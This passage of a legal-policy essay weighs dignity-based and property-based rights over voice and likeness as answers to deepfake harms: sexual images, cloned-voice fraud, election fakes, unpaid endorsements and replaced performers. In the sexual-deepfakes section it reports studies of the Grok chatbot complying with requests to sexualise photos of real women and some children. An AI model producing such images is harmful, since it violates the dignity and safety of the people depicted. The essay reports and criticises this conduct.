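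The sponsors reply that the bill already protects speech. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, points to the exceptions and the new counter-notice, and lists YouTube, TikTok and OpenAI among the bill's supporters. According to Roll Call, Chris Coons told the committee that the text was a "real compromise", and Senator Alex Padilla, who still had concerns, agreed that it had improved. Raw Story reports that when Cruz objected on the Senate floor, Blackburn replied that the bill targeted scams that would clearly be illegal offline.

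Support from large platforms shows that they can accept the procedure, but the videos removed would be their users'. Blackburn's answer about scams describes the bill's best use, but the bill covers much more than scams. The exceptions are reasonably broad, but they help a satirist only if the platform applies them or the satirist can afford to go to court.

Congress could fix much of this without weakening the right. It could extend the protection for reasonable mistakes to satire, criticism and news, accept electronic signatures on counter-notices, and require platforms to restore material unless the complainant sues. The teacher would lose very little protection. No platform could reasonably mistake a convincing fake recording of her insulting a colleague for news, and the pupil would struggle to call it satire if everyone at the school believed it.

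## Which harms each ground reaches

People use AI copies of voices and likenesses to make pornography, steal money, mislead voters, advertise products and avoid hiring performers. A right over a voice or likeness belongs to the person copied, so it works best when that person suffers the harm and can find whoever caused it. Often someone else suffers the harm, or nobody can find who made the copy.

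### Sexual deepfakes

Writers often repeat that 96% of deepfakes are pornographic. *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (Alma Eggers, Verfassungsblog, 2026) repeats the figure, and *Deepfakes* (Hugenholtz, 2026) estimates 90%. Neither cites a source. The 96% comes from Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake-detection software. In 2019 its researchers found 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 14,056 of them as pornography, nearly all on websites devoted to deepfake pornography. They did not count still images, audio or anything people shared privately. The figure reflects where people posted face-swap videos seven years ago and is a poor guide to what they make now.

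The best recent evidence comes from Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into the social network X. In December 2025, xAI let users edit pictures by tagging Grok in a public reply. Many asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and some did the same with photographs of children. Making and posting such a picture used to require a special tool, a photograph, a private session and somewhere to post the result. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that Grok reduced this to one public request.

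The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made in 11 days. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 as sexualised, which gives about 3 million in total, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It also estimated that 23,000 of the images showed children, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports. That estimate corresponds to about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000.

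The CCDH did not look at the users' requests or the original photographs, or try to determine consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the 3 million images may therefore show people who agreed. Fontana and colleagues used a narrower test some weeks later. They collected 2 million public conversations with Grok and kept those in which Grok had generated an image. A second AI model then checked whether the user had asked for a sexual image of a real person and whether Grok had complied. The model flagged 2,643 conversations, but after human checks the researchers put the number at about 1,500.

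| | CCDH | Fontana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 11 days from late December 2025 | 19 February to 27 March 2026 |
| Sample | 20,000 images | About 50,000 conversations with an image |
| What counted | Any sexualised image of a person | A sexual image of a real person, made at a user's request |
| Share | 65% | About 3% |

The definitions explain part of the gap. X had also limited the feature to paying users on 8–9 January and added technical blocks a few days later, so Grok was probably complying less often by February. The second study may miss some cases, because the researchers could no longer retrieve the images from 1,436 conversations, and X may have removed some of those images for breaking its rules. The two studies show that the pornographic share depends so heavily on where and when one looks that a single percentage for all deepfakes means very little.

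Fontana and colleagues classed 81% of the targets as feminine-presenting and 23% as private individuals. Surveys can also find victims whose pictures never appear in public. In a 2025 survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 by Thorn, a child-protection charity, 6% said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them.

A dignity-based right fits this harm well because the claimant need not prove a lost fee or a deceived viewer. It can also cover pictures that criminal laws do not. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers nudity and sexual conduct, so it probably does not help a woman whose photo Grok has edited to show her in a bikini. In the conversations that Fontana and colleagues analysed, 54% of the requests were for a sexualised outfit and 42% were to remove clothing or increase nudity, with some overlap. A rule based only on the consent of the person depicted covers both kinds of request.

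A property-based right gives most of these women little, because they had no fee to lose. Adult performers are an exception, since a fake competes with pictures they sell. But calling the right property may get a picture removed sooner. In an experiment on X that Fontana and colleagues describe, Qiwei and colleagues (2024) reported some AI-generated nude images as non-consensual nudity and others as copyright violations. X removed none of the first group within three weeks but removed the second quickly. It risked losing legal protection if it ignored a copyright complaint. The experiment took place before the TAKE IT DOWN Act created a similar risk for intimate images, so it is good evidence that platforms respond to liability but weaker evidence that the liability must come from property.

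Neither dignity rights nor property rights help much against an anonymous maker. Criminal law has trouble too. Fontana and colleagues cite Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), who found that a new American regulation did not reduce activity on three forums where people make these images. Grok is easier to deal with in one respect, because the companies behind the tool and the platform are known. Regulators can order them to change the product, whereas a woman's lawsuit can at best address pictures of herself. Individual lawsuits could not keep up with the CCDH's estimated rate of 190 sexualised images a minute.

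Regulation has been slow as well. The European Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act in early 2026. It was still unfinished on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) wrote in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) had reported in June that Grok was still hosting such images. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, also began an inquiry after the Grok reports, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In September, Ofcom (2026) told technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

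An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in December. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced its existing ones. She is right about the delay in enforcement, but a ban on the tool is simpler to apply than a duty to assess risks, because a regulator doesn't have to argue about whether X's assessment was good enough. Data protection law can also work quickly. In October 2025, Italy's regulator issued an urgent order against a service that people used to make synthetic nudes, according to DLA Piper's *Deepfakes and the law* (2026).

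### Fraud by cloned voice

In a common version of this fraud, someone clones a relative's voice, phones the family and asks for money for an emergency. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center first reported AI-related complaints separately in its 2025 figures. It received about 22,000, with losses of about $893 million, or roughly 4% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to internet crime.

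The FBI's figures on AI-related fraud come from victims' reports, so they leave out people who never complained or never realised that a voice was synthetic. The $893 million total also includes AI-written messages and fake investment videos, so cloned voices account for only part of it. The total gives a fair idea of the scale of AI-related fraud, but it doesn't measure how often criminals clone a voice.

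Suppose a fraudster clones the retired nurse's voice from her voicemail greeting, rings her sister and gets $8,000. The sister has lost the money, but the nurse holds the right over the voice, so neither account gets the sister her money back. The nurse could claim the price of lending her voice to one phone call on the property account, which is close to nothing, or claim for her distress at being used this way on the dignity account.

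The NO FAKES Act covers only public replicas, so it would not apply to a private scam call. Senator Blackburn's argument that the bill targets scams is stronger for advertisements. In *Reframing Deepfakes*, Rothman (2026) gives the examples of a fake Tom Hanks promoting a dental plan and a fake Taylor Swift promoting cookware. Hanks could use a likeness right to get the advertisement removed, which would also protect other viewers, but people who had already paid would need a different law to recover their money.

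Criminal law can cover the private call. Since 2024, it has been an offence in France to show or play AI-generated content of a person to the public "or a third party", such as the sister, without the depicted person's consent, unless the content is obviously artificial or labelled. Italy's offence, created in 2025, requires unjust harm and a fake capable of misleading people, and carries one to five years in prison. Benabou (2026), in *Deepfakes and Private Rights in the Perspective of EU Law*, describes both offences and argues that criminal law already deals with most scams and sexual extortion. Requiring a licence fee would hardly deter fraudsters who already ignore the risk of prison.

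The police still have to find the fraudster, who may be abroad, but payment rules can help the sister even if he is never found. Since October 2024, British banks have generally had to reimburse people up to £85,000 when fraudsters trick them into making a domestic bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, so both have a reason to stop suspicious payments. American law generally doesn't require a refund when customers make the transfer themselves. For this harm, extending the British rule would probably help victims more than any right over a voice.

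### Political impersonation

Nobody seems to publish an official count of political deepfakes. In one of the more careful attempts, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024 and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Their cases came from a magazine's collection, so they show what journalists noticed, not how often people use AI this way. The deceptive cases can still be serious. A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote, so the video evidently didn't lose her the election, but it could matter in a close one.

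A faked withdrawal announcement harms the candidate and the voters in different ways. Connolly had a good complaint on the dignity account, because the fake made her appear to announce a decision she had not made. The property account fits badly, because candidates do not sell such announcements. The voters have no claim under either account, although the maker hoped to deceive them. Eggers argues that political deepfakes threaten the public more than the politician, which seems right for a fake withdrawal but less so for a fake that makes a politician look corrupt.

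Likeness rights also do not protect the public from a deceptive deepfake when the person in it has consented. In 2023 New York's mayor, Eric Adams, sent residents recorded calls in which a clone of his voice spoke languages he does not speak, including Mandarin and Yiddish. The calls did not disclose the use of AI, and some residents believed that he spoke their language. Adams had authorised the clone, so no right over his voice could help them. Likeness rights deal only with whether the person in a deepfake agreed to it, so Rothman asks separately whether it deceives the public.

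Labelling rules deal with the second harm. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes, with a lighter duty for satire and art. The requirement would cover a mayor's office but not someone making a video for personal reasons. China goes further and requires both visible labels and hidden markers in the file, DLA Piper notes. These rules work on campaigns and companies that can be fined, but someone who wants to fake a candidate's withdrawal will leave the label off.

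American regulators have had some success with older laws. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, the political consultant Steve Kramer sent voters calls that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to discourage them from voting. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under its rules on disguising a caller's number, but a jury acquitted him of the state criminal charges in 2025. Laws aimed at the content of election deepfakes are harder to defend in court. Rothman reports that a federal judge struck one down in California in 2025, partly because it covered too little of the problem and discriminated by viewpoint.

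### Unpaid commercial use

Record companies have the clearest figures for copying that exploits fame. In early 2025, Sony Music told the British government that it had asked for the removal of more than 75,000 deepfakes of its artists. Sony has an interest in stronger rights, and its figure counts only its own requests for artists it monitors. Nobody is searching in the same way for copies of session singers or audiobook narrators, so the figure doesn't measure how often they are copied.

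Dignity and property both work as grounds here, as the Yin and Lehmann cases showed. The main danger of the property account is that the person may no longer control the right. Mundy (2026), in *Limits of AI-Generated Performance Licensing*, asks what would happen if companies with very broad publicity rights used them to make deepfakes of the people who signed the contracts. These contracts include the release that contestants sign for *America's Got Talent*. The NCAA has also claimed perpetual ownership of college players' likeness rights.

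Rothman calls such copies "deceptively-authorized" because the company has legal permission, but the person never knowingly agreed to the use and the public assumes that she did. Ordinary users face a milder version of this risk, because the terms of X and Instagram let the companies modify what people upload. Dignity is the better ground for dealing with these contracts, since it explains why signing a general release should not count as consent to every later use.

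Copyright can also defeat an American performer's claim. In *Laws v. Sony Music* (2006), a singer objected when Sony used one of her recordings in a new song without asking. The federal appeals court held that the copyright owner could license the recording, and that federal copyright law displaced her claim under California's publicity law. A court might treat a voice clone differently, because a clone need not reuse any of the original sounds. Still, a state publicity right is less secure than the word "property" suggests, because someone else may own the recording and federal law takes priority. Congress could change this by creating a federal right like the one in the NO FAKES Act.

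Customers are also harmed if they buy a pan because they think Taylor Swift recommends it. They can sometimes use consumer protection or advertising law, whether or not she consented. If the seller is an anonymous shop in another country, neither Swift nor the customers will easily recover anything, and getting the imitation removed is the realistic remedy. Even then, it may be removed in only one country. According to Karttunen, the Danish rules would lead the largest platforms to block illegal imitations only within Denmark, so a Danish singer's fans in Sweden could still see them.

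### Replacement of performers

Lost work is the hardest of these harms to measure. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer, which uses its own software to identify AI-generated tracks, said it was receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about a third of all new music delivered to it. But it had earlier estimated that AI music made up only about 0.5% of listening, so AI has displaced far less human music than its share of uploads would suggest. Neither figure shows how many musicians have lost work, and evidence on actors' and narrators' earnings is similarly incomplete.

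Likeness rights help performers replaced by AI only if the replacement looks or sounds like a particular person, so they cannot stop an invented performer such as Tilly Norwood. Stopping such characters would require a right against characters that resemble no particular person, which makes no sense as a right over one's own identity.

Benabou suggests that European performers could rely on their existing rights in their performances. People who want a new Janis Joplin song copy her singing, not her speaking voice from interviews, so the value comes from her work as a performer. If courts read "performance" broadly, a clone that extracts this value could infringe her rights in her performances even though she never sang the new song. The argument is promising for a clone of one singer but weakens as the developer adds other singers, because it gets harder to show whose performances produced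 the result.

Rothman thinks the law should generally allow synthetic performers if the public knows what they are. She argues that actors already had to accept losing jobs to reality television and animation, and that unions can bargain over the rest. The comparison is partly fair, but synthetic performers, unlike reality shows, are trained on actors' past work. Her point about disclosure is easier to accept. In a survey for Deezer, 97% of 9,000 people could not correctly identify which of three tracks were AI-generated, so listeners who prefer human musicians need to be told. New York has required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers since June 2026, and fines them $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. Labels let people choose, but they don't restore jobs if people choose the cheaper product.

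### How to design the rights

One response to this variety is to divide the right itself. Post and Rothman (2020), in *The First Amendment and the Right(s) of Publicity*, argue that American publicity law combines four interests:

- control over the use of one's *performances*, which a clone that narrates an audiobook threatens;
- the *commercial value* of one's identity, which a fake endorsement exploits;
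- *autonomy*, or control over how others use one's identity, which the nurse's neighbour ignored;
- *dignity*, which a sexual deepfake attacks.

Post and Rothman propose treating each kind of harm as a separate claim, with its own elements and its own test for free speech. This explains some decisions that otherwise look inconsistent. Colorado's highest court held in 2001 that people could not use rights over their likenesses to stop newsworthy publications, yet the U.S. Supreme Court had let Hugo Zacchini sue over a news broadcast of his cannonball act. Post and Rothman say the Colorado court was protecting feelings, while the Supreme Court was protecting a performance. For performances, they would borrow copyright's protections for speech, such as fair use, according to a review in Jotwell. Separate claims would also help courts decide what people can sell or leave to heirs. A singer could,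 for example, transfer control of her performances and keep her claim for degrading uses.

Separating the four interests is more precise than choosing between dignity and property for everything. It is also more complex, since one fake advertisement could involve all four, and a moderator at a video site is unlikely to sort them out. All four interests belong to the person copied, so the framework doesn't cover harm to the nurse's sister or to Irish voters. Rothman's later question about deception does cover it, but that question has to be answered under laws outside publicity rights.

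Benabou, writing in the *Columbia Journal of Law & the Arts*, opposes extending intellectual property to everyone's likeness. She argues that society grants such rights to encourage creative work and investment, and nobody creates their own face. Ownership would encourage trade in identities, including by parents who "sell" their children's likenesses. It would also do little for the public, because the owner's consent would legitimize a fake without making it any less deceptive. She would rather strengthen platforms' duties, make it easier to prove that an AI output drew on protected work, and create separate rules for the dead based on respect for their memory.

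Her point about consent is persuasive, and Mayor Adams's calls illustrate it. Some of her other objections are weaker. She asks who would dare photograph a crowd of ten thousand if each person owned their image, but the Danish and American bills cover realistic digital imitations, not ordinary photographs. She also calls the Danish government's argument about faster removal fallacious, because copyright owners struggle with platforms too. The experiment on X suggests that the argument has some force, even if a legislature could make removal just as fast without a property right.

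In *Deepfake Bills in Denmark and the Netherlands*, published by Wolters Kluwer, Hugenholtz, a Dutch professor of intellectual property law, argues that privacy law should address injuries to privacy and reputation, and that media or election law should address threats to trust and democracy. He accepts that performers should control replicas of their performances. His main objection to a wider right is that people could license it, so the law would encourage deepfakes instead of restraining them. He also imagines technology companies buying ordinary people's rights and later selling deepfakes of those people to their grieving relatives.

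This criticism fits the Dutch bill better than the Danish one. The Dutch bill would allow licensing and protect people for 70 years after death. As he acknowledges, Denmark's general right would require strict consent, and only the performers' right could be assigned. Licensing can also reduce unauthorised copies while increasing authorised ones, and whether that is an improvement depends on how well the law protects the people who sign. Still, the European Commission shares his doubt that intellectual property is the right category. It told the Danish government in a letter that protecting personal characteristics seemed at odds with the purpose of intellectual property.

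Eggers supports a property right, particularly for performers. She argues that a deepfake uses a person's appearance without recording a real moment of their life, so it is easier to separate from the person than a photograph is. She also says that personality rights mainly let people object, and that courts lack settled ways to value a voice. She wants the property right to come with moral rights at least as strong as those European authors have. *Moral rights* protect artists' personal tie to their work even after they have sold the economic rights. For sexual deepfakes, she would rely on stricter measures, many of them based on personality rights.

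Moral rights could also give performers some control over the context in which their work appears, as a French case that Benabou describes shows. The singer Jean Ferrat objected when one of his songs appeared on a compilation with pro-Nazi songs. France's highest court held in 2006 that a compilation likely to change the meaning of his performance needed his special permission, even though he had assigned the recording rights. The same rule might let an actor who has licensed her voice stop its use in an advertisement for a payday lender. But Eggers understates what personality rights already do for performers, since German courts award notional licence fees under them.

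These scholars disagree less about performers than their papers' titles suggest. Hugenholtz and Eggers would both give performers a right over digital imitations, and Benabou thinks a publicity right for people whose image has economic value may be worth discussing. *AI's Erasure of Talent* (2026) goes further and argues for extending copyright to performers' likenesses. The main dispute is over people who aren't performers. A licensable right would bring a private person little income, and they might sign it away. This favours dignity as the basis, unless treating the right as property gets imitations removed faster.

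Enforcement problems limit all of these designs. Hugenholtz reports that a study for the Dutch justice ministry concluded in 2022 that existing law already prohibited harmful deepfakes but was difficult to enforce. Karabegovic (2026) compares American and European law in *Deepfakes, the Right of Publicity, and the Right to One’s Own Image* and similarly finds that neither removes the basic obstacles to protection. The last column of the table therefore lists the laws that could provide most of the protection when a claim by the person copied cannot.

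| Harm | Dignity-based right | Property-based right | Where both fail | Other law that does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Strong; covers private people and images short of nudity | Weak, except for adult performers; the label may speed removal | Anonymous makers; too many images for individual lawsuits | **Criminal law**, platform duties and bans on undressing tools |
| Fraud by cloned voice | A claim for the person copied, but not for the person who paid | Almost nothing for a private call; some help against fake advertisements | The deceived relative; a fraudster abroad | **Fraud law** and bank reimbursement |
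| Political impersonation | Helps the politician, subject to free expression | Poor fit | Deceived voters; fakes the politician authorised | **Labelling law**, election law and telephone rules |
| Unpaid commercial use | Strong, including where a contract is too broad | Strong, with a market measure of loss | Deceived customers; anonymous foreign sellers | Consumer protection and advertising law |
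| Replacement of performers | Only if the copy is recognisable | Only if the copy is recognisable | A synthetic performer who resembles nobody | Union agreements, with **labelling law** for audiences |
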